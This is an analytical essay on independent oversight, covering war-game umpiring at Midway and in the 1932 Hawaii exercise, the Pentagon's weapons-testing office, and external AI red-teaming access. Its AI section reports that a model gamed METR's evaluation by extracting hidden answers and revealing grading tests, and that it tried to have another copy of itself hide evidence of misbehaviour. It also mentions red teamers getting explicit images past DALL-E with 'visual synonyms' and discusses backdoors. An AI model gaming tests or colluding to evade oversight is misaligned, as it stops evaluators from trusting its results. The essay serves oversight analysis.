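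He describes a classroom game in which a small fleet needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, and wrecked a much larger fleet by rolling one five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in 10,000. Officers who play a game only once cannot see that such a result is an outlier, as analysts who run a simulation thousands of times can.

A chief umpire who corrects only the rolls that hurt his own side biases the game, even if he can defend every correction. A die that gives one, three or five hits with equal probability averages three hits. If the umpire cuts every five-hit roll to three but lets the one-hit rolls stand, the average falls to about 2.3. The most serious part of Fuchida and Okumiya's charge is therefore that the changes always favoured Japan. Nobody can check that claim without a list of the original rulings.

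One argument that returning the *Kaga* to play was normal practice comes from the Royal Navy's 1921 war game rules, quoted on the blog Naval Wargames. The rules advised against any fixed method of assessing damage and told officers to take back a move if it rested on a mistake that nobody would make at sea. The blogger infers that a ship could return to play on second thoughts, and that Japan may have borrowed the rules from Britain, with which it had a naval treaty until 1923. But the blogger had not seen the Japanese rules, so this shows only that resets were accepted in at least one navy.

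The second argument is Alan Zimm's, as reported in a reader's comment on Naval Wargames. He argues that the next game examined a different operation, and that playing it without the carriers it required would have had little point. That justifies restoring the ship, but the Fiji operation depended on what was left after Midway, so the loss of a carrier was also a finding about the Fiji plan. The staff could have recorded the loss of the *Kaga* at Midway and then restored her for the second game. After the real battle, Japan postponed and later cancelled its South Pacific operations because it had lost four carriers.

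### What the planners did with the warning

Rubel's own criticism of the games is about a question the planners seem to have ignored, not about the dice. Someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese carrier force, under Vice Admiral Chuichi Nagumo, while it was raiding Midway. The plan relied on surprise, and the planners had no time to write another. Admitting that American carriers might be waiting would have meant admitting that surprise might fail. Rubel writes that they did not order more searches in the direction an ambush might come from. His source is again Fuchida's book.

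Naval Wargames replies that the games did produce a precaution. Nagumo received an order to keep half his torpedo bombers armed to attack ships, in case American carriers appeared unexpectedly. The blog accepts that the Japanese later ignored the orders that came from the games.

The staff played another round that ended on 25 May. This time the American carriers came out to fight, and they sank one Japanese carrier and damaged two before both American carriers were lost. There is no sign that Ugaki changed this result, although such losses would have upset the timetable for the rest of the year. The round also exposed a gap in the planned air searches for American ships, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Countdown to Midway 27 May 1942* (2009). Some officers objected that the main fleet would be too far away to support Nagumo. Nagumo's staff assured Yamamoto that they could cope,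 and the carriers sailed on 27 May. The honest ruling could do little good because it came only two days before departure and nobody was obliged to act on it.

### Who appointed the American umpires

The US Navy ran its major Fleet Problems, numbered I to XXI, between 1923 and 1940 (The Tides of History, *Book Review*, 2020). It cancelled a twenty-second because of the war. *To Train the Fleet for War* (Nofi, 2010) examines each problem in detail. They were the high point of the year's training, with parts of the fleet fighting mock battles against each other. Using real ships and aircraft showed how far a force could travel and how fast it could launch, but umpires had to judge how much damage a bomb would have done.

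Surviving documents show how this worked in a related exercise, Grand Joint Exercise No. 4, which the Army and Navy held in Hawaii in February 1932. A Blue force had to recapture Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor is, from a Black garrison. Admiral Richard Leigh commanded Blue, which had 27,250 real officers and men according to Time's *Army & Navy*. The Joint Board, which planned for both services, set out the problem and the umpire system in *Grand Joint Exercise Number 4, to Be Held in Hawaii, 1932*. A Navy Department letter, *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4 to be held in Hawaii, 1932* (1931), specified who would fill the Navy's posts.

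| Post | Who filled it |
|---|---|
| Chief umpires | One Army officer and one Navy officer; the Navy's was the commander-in-chief of the US Fleet |
| Assistant to the Navy's chief umpire | A member of the Naval War College staff, chosen by the college's president |
| Senior umpire for Blue | A representative of the General Board, the Navy's panel of senior advisers |
| Senior umpire for Black | An Army officer |
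| Umpires on Blue ships | Naval officers chosen by the Blue commander |
| Umpires on Black ships | Naval officers chosen by the commander of Black's naval forces |

These umpires were not strictly independent. The commander-in-chief, Admiral Frank Schofield, was the superior of the admiral leading the attack, and each side chose the umpires who sailed on its own ships. But a ship's umpire could not declare any vessel sunk or totally disabled; only the chief umpires and Blue's senior umpire could. And unlike Ugaki, who shared his authority with nobody outside the Japanese navy, the two chief umpires came from services with opposite interests in the outcome, because the Navy was attacking an island that the Army defended.

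Rubel doubts that a game's sponsor will notice results it dislikes, or that contractors who hope for more work will point them out. He sees more promise in the service colleges, if nobody can fire their staff for an uncomfortable result. He also wants the head of the sponsoring organisation to receive the findings directly from the people who ran the game, before the organisation's own staff filters them. One umpire in the 1932 exercise came from the Naval War College, but he was only an assistant.

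### How the attacker kept its freedom

The Joint Board gave each side its forces, its objective and a starting time, and left the plan to the commander. Blue and Black received separate descriptions of the situation. Both commanders sent their plans to Washington by 1 January for the umpires' use, and the U.S. Navy ordered special care to keep each side's information from the other. Time noted that the organisers also withheld news of the exercise until it was over, so that neither side could benefit from press reports. The umpires therefore knew the attacker's plan, which was kept from the defender.

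Written rules limited what the organisers could improvise. The Naval War College Archives' *Instructions for the Guidance of Commanders and Umpires* (1931) is five pages long and dated about six weeks before the exercise. Neither side could use imaginary aircraft, and Black could not use imaginary forces of any kind. The defenders knew from their briefing that a Blue fleet had sailed and was probably heading for Oahu, so only the time, direction and method of the attack could surprise them.

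### The raid on Oahu

Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell commanded Blue's two carriers, the *Saratoga* and the *Lexington*. He described their attack in the U.S. Navy's *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932), which he signed two weeks after the exercise. Before dawn on Sunday, 7 February, he began launching about 150 aircraft from 40 miles off Oahu. They attacked the airfields and Schofield Barracks, the Army's main post, and met little opposition. Some of the parked aircraft they machine-gunned at Ford Island, in Pearl Harbor, turned out to be dummies.

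The carriers were damaged because they stayed close to the island. A submarine fired two torpedoes at the *Saratoga* that morning, and an umpire assessed the damage at 19%. On 10 February a bomb added 26% and put her flight deck out of action, and on 11 February an attack by Black fighters added another 25%, bringing the total to 70%. By then the umpires had halved her speed. Unlike Ugaki's staff with the *Kaga*, they never erased damage to help the exercise along.

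The umpires did make allowances. They assumed that the *Saratoga*'s aircraft had been in the air when the bomb hit and let them move to the *Lexington*, provided that they landed there before fighting again. The hit still counted, so Blue could continue with only one working flight deck.

Yarnell thought many of the rulings were wrong. On the morning of 10 February he had 56 fighters available. The umpires first ruled that he had lost 16 of them in that day's fighting, and by evening the chief umpire had left him with three. Yarnell believed that in a real war Blue would have controlled the air by then and still had both carriers.

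In his report to the U.S. Navy, he wrote that his estimates often "differ radically from the umpire rulings". He explained that umpires had to rule quickly, on incomplete information and under rules that could have artificial effects. He gave the evidence for his own figures target by target. For example, the hangars and other installations at Wheeler Field had received 62 bombs of 116 pounds each, which he judged would have destroyed tools, spare parts and other equipment. He based such estimates on the First World War, target practice and weapons tests, but also on the opinions of airmen who believed in their weapon. He conceded that one group of bombers had wasted its attack because the Army had already moved the ammunition it was aiming at.

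War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, supports his complaint, saying that the umpires imposed heavy losses on the attackers and minimised the damage ashore. That doesn't prove his own estimates were right, but readers can compare them with the rulings because his report contains both. The report was confidential, but copies went to his superiors, the Naval War College, the Bureau of Aeronautics, the carrier squadrons and the officer who had commanded Black's naval forces, so the people who would plan the next exercise could read it.

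The Navy also customarily held a critique after a Fleet Problem, where officers from both sides reviewed what had happened. An attacker could dispute a ruling there in front of the officers he had fought. A written dissent like Yarnell's could also reach people who had not attended. For the Japanese war game, even the name of the officer who played the Americans is lost.

Later writers have embellished the story. The battleships in the exercise were on Yarnell's own side, but We Are The Mighty, a popular military website, claims that his aircraft "destroyed" every one. It also claims that the umpires declared him the winner but changed their minds after the defenders complained. Yarnell recorded no such reversal, although he had good reason to mention one. American Heritage's *Early Warning* says he sought out bad weather to hide his ships. He launched in rain squalls, but his report shows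 that he had shifted course southward on the crossing to avoid bad weather.

### How far the results changed plans

After the raid, Yarnell told the U.S. Navy that an enemy would more probably use the outlying islands as air bases and keep its carriers out of range. He doubted that any nation would ever have enough carriers to justify risking them against shore defences when it had other means. According to War Room, the raid revealed gaps in Pearl Harbor's defences. It is often remembered as an ignored warning of the Japanese carrier attack there in December 1941, but Yarnell himself did not draw that warning from it. Fairer umpires might have credited him with more damage, but they would not have changed his judgement.

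His recommendations concerned the fleet's own needs: more carriers, more light warships to protect a raiding force, and a reserve of aircraft kept out of early raids to support the landing. The last two came from his own experience, since he had few aircraft left when the troops went ashore on 12 February.

Officers were slow to accept the results of some other American games. In the 1920s and 1930s, games at the Naval War College repeatedly indicated that a fleet sailing to relieve the Philippines would need bases in the Mariana, Caroline and Marshall islands on the way. Rubel writes that the Navy still took many years to give up the idea of a direct thrust from Pearl Harbor, whose supporters prevailed until the mid-1930s. No umpire had overruled the games' finding, which was correct, but many officers did not want to accept it. Yamamoto's staff had far less time to change their minds, with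 less than five weeks between their first game and the battle.

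## The Pentagon's test office: independence set by statute

The officers who planned each of the US Navy's interwar exercises gave the umpires their authority, and could have chosen differently the next year. Congress gave the Pentagon's weapons testers more secure authority in 1983, when it created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by law. The director's office, DOT&E, oversees trials of new weapons and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. It is part of the Department of Defense, so it is less of an outsider than an external red team. But the law separates it from the officials who develop and buy weapons, and gives it powers that those officials cannot take away. In 2025 the Secretary of Defense cut the office's civilian posts by about three-quarters without any change to that law.

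### Why Congress did not leave testing to the services

The Army, Navy and Air Force test the weapons they themselves asked for. By the time a weapon is ready for a realistic trial, the service has usually spent years defending its cost before Congress, and a bad result gives opponents a reason to cut its funding. The officers who run the trial may depend for promotion on people who want it to go well.

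*Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), refers to the history of the M-16, an Army rifle that jammed in combat in Vietnam. In 1986, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's job. In these tests, testers fire real munitions at a vehicle or aircraft to see what happens to it and its crew. Congress made the change after Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the performance of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

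### The director's position

The President appoints the director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* requires the President to choose solely on fitness for the job, without regard to party. The President can dismiss the director for any reason, but must tell both houses of Congress what the reason was. The President could therefore still dismiss a director over an unwelcome report, but it would be difficult to do so quietly.

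The director advises the Secretary of Defense and the two under secretaries responsible for buying weapons and for research, but is independent of both under secretaries and of every other official in charge of acquisition. Until 1993 the law was stricter, requiring the director to report to the Secretary personally, with no one else reviewing the reports first. Congress removed that requirement, then in 1994 gave the director the right to take views directly to the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary without anyone's approval.

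### What the office decides and what it does not

Factories usually build a new weapon in small numbers first, a stage called low-rate initial production, and move to full-rate production once the department is satisfied with it. Congress placed the test between the two stages. Suppose the Army plans to buy 500 vehicles and a fault would cost $200,000 to repair in each one. The repairs would cost $6 million if testers found the fault after 30 vehicles had been built, but $100 million if the Army found it after all 500.

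The main rules are in the testing chapter of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. They divide the decisions about a major weapon as follows.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether the test plan and its funding are adequate | The director, in writing, before testing can begin |
| How many units to buy for the test | The director |
| How to carry out the approved test | The service, with the director's observers present if the director wants them |
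| What the report concludes | The director |
| Whether to start full-rate production | The Department of Defense, once Congress has received the report |
| How much money to request for the office | The Secretary of Defense |

The test must be a field trial under realistic combat conditions, with typical troops using the weapon. A computer model or a review of design documents cannot replace it. The director can see any records or data in the department that the office needs, including the services' own test results.

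After a test, the director reports on whether it was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Effective means that the weapon does its job against an enemy, and suitable means that it is also reliable enough, and easy enough to maintain, for ordinary units to keep it working. The congressional defence committees must receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it, though the Secretary may attach comments. Van Riper's report on Millennium Challenge had no such protection, because the command he was criticising controlled its release outside the Pentagon.

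The director must also send Congress an annual report on all operational testing by 31 January. The services may comment on the draft, and the director prints their comments in an appendix, but if a service misses the deadline, the director can publish without that service's comments. If a report to Congress is classified, the director must also send a version that anyone may read. In 2022 Congress extended this rule to reports marked "controlled unclassified", a label for information that is sensitive but not secret.

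The office cannot cancel a weapon. The department must wait for the director's report before it starts full-rate production, but it can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable. The department can also send a weapon to the troops before full-rate production, in which case the director must report as soon as practicable after that decision. The director can only advise on developmental testing, the engineering trials during design, so a serious fault may be several years old before the office has the authority to test for it.

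The weapon programme pays for the test from its own budget, which would look like a conflict of interest in a private audit. This arrangement matters less here because the director must approve the planned funding before the test starts, and the programme cannot pay for a smaller test than the director has accepted. The office's salaries come from a separate budget, which the Secretary proposes and Congress approves.

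### Limits on contractors

A weapon's manufacturer knows more about it than anyone else and has the most to lose from a bad result. The U.S. Code bars its employees from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon. Employees who would operate, maintain or support the weapon in a real war are exempt, because a test without them would be less realistic.

The director's office also hires outside analysts, but it may not hire anyone to advise on testing a system they helped to develop, produce or test for a military service or another contractor. The director can waive this ban by stating in writing that enough has been done to keep the advice impartial. The department's Inspector General then reviews the waiver, and the director must describe it in the annual report to Congress.

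The rule on criteria is stricter. A contractor who worked on a system may not help decide what data the testers collect or how they judge performance, and the director cannot waive this rule. The only exception is for contractors whose earlier work was solely testing for the federal government. The distinction is sensible, because a colleague can find the errors of a biased analyst who works to fixed criteria, whereas a biased choice of criteria affects every result that follows.

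### The Osprey: effective but not suitable

The V-22 Osprey, which the Navy was developing for the Marine Corps, takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In April 2000, one crashed in Arizona during the operational evaluation, killing 19 Marines. That autumn the Navy's own test organisation nevertheless judged the Osprey both effective and suitable. But Philip Coyle, then director of the Pentagon's test office, reported in November that it was effective but not suitable, mainly because it was unreliable and needed too much maintenance.

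The Navy's testers and Coyle were judging the same evaluation, so their disagreement was about how much unreliability to accept. The law did not require anyone to settle it. Once Congress had Coyle's report, the Navy could start full-rate production, and it was due to decide in December whether to do so. On 11 December another Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines. The accident began with a leak in a hydraulic line, which confirmed Coyle's concern about reliability.

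The Pentagon grounded the aircraft and postponed the decision. Factories kept building Ospreys at a low rate while engineers changed the design, and in 2005, after a second evaluation, the office found the aircraft effective and suitable. The department approved full-rate production that September. It is unclear whether Coyle's report alone would have delayed the programme, because the crash came less than four weeks after it. But when Congress asked what had gone wrong, it already had the report's written account of the aircraft's poor reliability.

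### Does independent testing delay weapons?

Defense Secretary Hegseth argued for speed in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. He said the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". The argument has merit, because troops go on using the old weapon while testers examine the new one, and the new one may still be safer despite its known faults. Congress partly accepted this argument in 2017, when it allowed the services to send lawmakers their own comparison of a new weapon with the equipment it would replace.

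Members of Congress have also suspected the office of slowing purchases. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes an earlier round of reform in which the armed services committees set out to examine anyone able to delay a purchase, starting with DOT&E. J. Michael Gilmore, then its director, replied that tests could not give up rigour to save time and money.

The evidence on delay is thin and hard to interpret. In a December 2025 review of the Pentagon's testing, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal departments for Congress, wrote that weapon programmes had named problems discovered in testing as one cause of their delays. But if a radar fails its trial and takes a year to repair, testing did not cause that delay, since the radar would have needed the repair anyway. Critics would need to show how long sound weapons had waited for a test plan, a firing range or a report.

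The cost of testing is no clearer. In 2017 Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a consistent way to collect data on the expected and actual costs of testing major weapons, which suggests that the Pentagon did not have good figures then. Hegseth estimated that a smaller office would save more than $300 million a year, but that figure covers only the office. It leaves out the programmes' own spending on tests and the cost of any faults that a smaller office would miss.

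### The order of May 2025

Hegseth signed the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), on 27 May 2025. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that affected the department's ability to deploy weapons quickly. He limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, put all its senior executives on leave, and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties. He also ended the office's contractor support within seven days. The office had to wait 60 days before requesting contractors again, and the Deputy Secretary would review the request.

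Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cited sources who said that the office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defence system, had partly triggered the order. The memo does not mention Golden Dome, and the public evidence does not settle whether the sources are right. If they are, the department dismissed testers partly because of what they were about to test, which is much more serious than a search for savings.

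Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports 126 authorised civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's lower count of 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review of the reorganisation requested by the Senate, lists the authorised civilian posts in each part of the office.

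| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column adds up to 89, not 126, probably because the list leaves out two directorates that the reorganisation abolished. One of them had covered missile defence. Space and cyber have recovered most of their posts, while land warfare still has about a quarter of its former posts.

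### What the cut did to oversight

The number of weapon programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Not all of the fall was due to the staff cut. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) lists GAO's explanations, which include finished tests, cancelled or merged programmes, and the office's view that some programmes no longer needed oversight. The workload per post still rose, from about two programmes for every authorised civilian post before the order to nearly four now that the office is back to 45 posts.

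The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, including some in fields they did not know. They were short of expertise in electronic warfare in particular. A contractor ran the database of test data, and the end of its contract interrupted their access for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had dealt with the services at a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with unrecorded faults, but did not identify a weapon that had.

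A second problem, which predates the order, is that the office's formal mandate does not cover the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons that skips some of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on this route. Its staff feared that the services would choose the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The director can extend the mandate to a programme by designating it a major one under the U.S. Code, but the office then needs staff to oversee it.

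The order left the director's legal powers intact. The director still approves test plans, and the department still has to wait for a report before full-rate production. Congress wrote those rules so that a breach would be obvious, because the committees would be missing a report. The rule on staff was much looser. It entitled the director to "sufficient professional staff" but gave no number and no way to settle a dispute. Hegseth held that 30 civilians were enough for the office's core duties under the law. Anyone drafting an AI audit law would face the same difficulty with a word like "sufficient".

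Congress responded in December 2025 by amending the law. The Secretary must now request "sufficient" money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and must ensure that the office can afford to hire analysts from federally funded research centres. This restores a source of expertise the order had cut off, but Congress again did not define "sufficient". Congress also gave the director a new duty to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A Secretary who wants to move quickly could cite that duty to oppose a demanding test plan.

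Congress also asked the office to report within 60 days of the 2026 spending law on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. GAO has since suggested that lawmakers consider whether to put the faster programmes explicitly under the office's oversight and whether to restore its deputies' senior rank. The version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) that a committee reported in June has a section on the deputy directors. The Senate's version stalled in July, when a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

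### The reports disappear from public view

On 30 July 2026 the office's new director, Amy Henninger, closed public access to 25 years of its unclassified annual reports. Readers now need a card that the department issues only after an FBI background check. The department said that adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into a profile of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). That worry is reasonable for future reports, but it is a weak reason to withdraw old ones, which any foreign government could have copied years ago and which POGO (2026) has since put back online.

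Greg Williams, POGO's director of defence policy, told Bloomberg that the closure was also illegal. The law on the annual report requires a version for Congress with no restrictions on who may see it, and he cited a separate 2011 law that requires such reports to be posted online. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to explain the decision by 26 August.

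Congress had designed the law to stop the services and the Secretary from suppressing the director's findings, but the director restricted them herself. At Henninger's nomination hearing in 2025, Warren had asked her to promise that the office's reports would include as much public information as possible about problems with weapons. Henninger answered that they would, "to the maximum extent possible".

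## AI red teams under contract, and researchers without permission

By law, the Pentagon's test director can see any record the office needs, but an outside team that tests an AI model before its release usually gets only the access its agreement with the developer provides. Researchers without an agreement choose their own questions, but they have to wait until the model is released and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

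### How OpenAI runs a red-teaming campaign

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), written by OpenAI staff, describes the company's method.

OpenAI's staff first decide which risks to test, based on early results, the abilities they expect the new model to have gained, and the areas where content has caused trouble before. They then choose testers suited to those risks, who may be individual experts, academic groups or firms that specialise in red teaming. They prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act on its own and seek power for GPT-4, but were more concerned with misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3.

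Insiders set the first priorities because they know the model best at that stage. The testers can then widen the scope as far as their instructions allow. In an exploratory campaign they may test whatever they like, while in a structured one OpenAI may give them a fixed subject, a description of the attacker to imitate and a format for their findings. Some faults are hard to anticipate in a fixed brief. For example, red teamers found that GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked.

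OpenAI also chooses which version of the model to provide. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do without them, but it is harder to use, may be less capable than the finished product, and can produce findings that are obsolete by the release date. A later version lets testers attack the refusals and filters, but leaves engineers little time for repairs. Only the released product has every safeguard, including the systems that detect and respond to abuse, and by then the public is already using it.

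The interface affects what testers find. An application programming interface (API) lets them run large numbers of tests automatically, using a program to send prompts to the model. In the consumer product, they see what ordinary users will see. OpenAI also has feedback platforms that display several answers side by side. These platforms make comparison easier but steer testers towards set tasks.

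Testers usually record each prompt and answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and their reasons for it. After the campaign, OpenAI's staff decide whether each example breaks an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, whether to write one. If testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge they may, the company's view prevails.

Some findings have had clear effects. Red teamers discovered that they could get sexually explicit pictures past DALL-E's defences with "visual synonyms", descriptions of things that look like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. For DALL-E 3, it had GPT-4 write many prompts similar to the red team's and built an automatic test of whether the system refused or rewrote such prompts. The company can rerun a test like that on later models with little effort and without the red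 team.

This process suits a company that wants to find and fix faults. It is less suitable for reassuring outsiders, although Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among its four purposes. OpenAI selects the testers, sets the initial scope, supplies the model and chooses what to disclose in the system card, the public document that accompanies a release. The paper gives examples of findings that OpenAI acted on, but no count of those it set aside. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want accountability for the risks that red teams discover, and thresholds specified by somebody outside the company.

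They also worry that early access gives testers an advantage in their own research or business. They treat this as unfair to competitors, but the advantage also gives testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Time and confidentiality

In 2025, outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4. Later that year, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) collected these cases in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can find obvious weaknesses using existing tools, but usually can't design new tests or repeat those that failed.

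The best-documented outside evaluator is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do without human help. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen that anyone can download, so the developers could not cut off METR's access.

METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money.

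### GPT-5.6 Sol: a measurement that failed

METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

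METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Sol cheated too often for the measurement to work, because the result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it used its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade its work. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

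| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its judgement depended partly on the developer's data.

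OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. But METR wrote that if a future model misbehaves less often, an evaluator cannot tell from a traditional test before release whether the model has become safer or has learned to avoid detection, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

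OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information and not interfere with conclusions about risk. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. Legally, however, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR had published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model it tested in November 2025, under the same kind of agreement.

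OpenAI's right to block publication has limits. METR can freely publish anything based only on now-public information, and it can repeat many of its capability tests with an ordinary account once a model is on sale. OpenAI could withhold evidence from the railfree version, the raw reasoning and the internal incidents for much longer. METR relied heavily on that evidence to judge whether the model might be hiding something.

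Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed on the forum LessWrong what an earlier report on an OpenAI model had left out. The omissions included details of an "assurance checklist", longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report. He wrote that the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone. Outsiders can't verify that claim, but they at least know what kind of evidence is missing, which they wouldn't know if the report had been cut without explanation.

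### Claude Opus 5.5: ten days and a shared text

Anthropic's terms for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 were different. METR tested the model through an API over 10 business days under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). It used five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit, and approved the final text that appeared in Anthropic's system card. A right to edit gives a developer more control over the text than a right to remove secrets, although here METR had to agree to the result.

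METR evaluated whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not set out to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its own policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that Opus 5.5 was far from able to replace the company's researchers. It adds that internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development because of AI, and that findings from external testing were consistent with this. The summary does not name the testers at that point, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among those who tested the model before release. Anthropic's wording is compatible with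 METR's, but "consistent with" is much weaker than "confirmed by". A reader who saw only the executive summary could easily assume that METR had checked the company's thresholds.

More access does not always give the public more evidence. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

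### Three levels of access

Developers and evaluators have had no common way to describe how much access an evaluator had. Charnock and colleagues propose one that covers access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. They base it partly on the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but does not specify what else "appropriate" access requires.

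| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts before release; see the chain of thought; use versions without safety training; switch filters on and off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), outline of the training data, list of safeguards and how well they work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
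| AL2 | Also train the model further, see the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and see how the filters respond | Also settings for tools and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change the model's internal states, with full access to the filters | Also a breakdown of the training data and the developer's full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Large jumps where the release decision depends on the result |

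Specialists call these black-box, grey-box and white-box access. The levels are cumulative, but a developer can mix them, for example by offering deep access to the model but little information about its training data. Charnock and colleagues warn that one form of access often can't replace another. A hidden backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when a secret trigger appears in its input, may be very hard to find from outside, even for an evaluator who has seen the entire training set. Extensive documentation is also of little use in a short test, because evaluators don't have time to read it.

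METR had access to Opus 5.5 for half of the 20 business days required at this scale's lowest level. That does not prove a breach, because the Code's figure applies to most evaluations, not all. METR's list of what it received from OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol did not include further training or word probabilities, so its access to the model itself was of the AL1 kind.

Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly achievable, citing earlier cases in which developers let outsiders train a model further or see its word probabilities. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose developer does not let others download it. They worked from public information, so they may have missed private arrangements. They also expect the levels to need revision.

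### Missed dangers and false alarms

Charnock and colleagues argue that greater access makes evaluators less likely both to miss a dangerous ability that a model has and to report one that it lacks. The second claim may be surprising, since a team that looks harder might be expected to raise more false alarms.

Suppose a developer will delay any model that succeeds in at least 20% of attempts at some harmful task. A model with a true success rate of 15% should pass and one with a rate of 25% should not, but a short test often gives the wrong answer because luck affects each attempt.

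| True success rate | Type of mistake | Chance after 20 attempts | Chance after 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | False alarm | About 35% | About 3% |
| 25% | Missed danger | About 23% | About 4% |

With word probabilities, an evaluator can sometimes get a similar improvement from far fewer attempts. If the question has a short, fixed answer, the evaluator can read off how likely the model is to give it instead of estimating that from repeated attempts.

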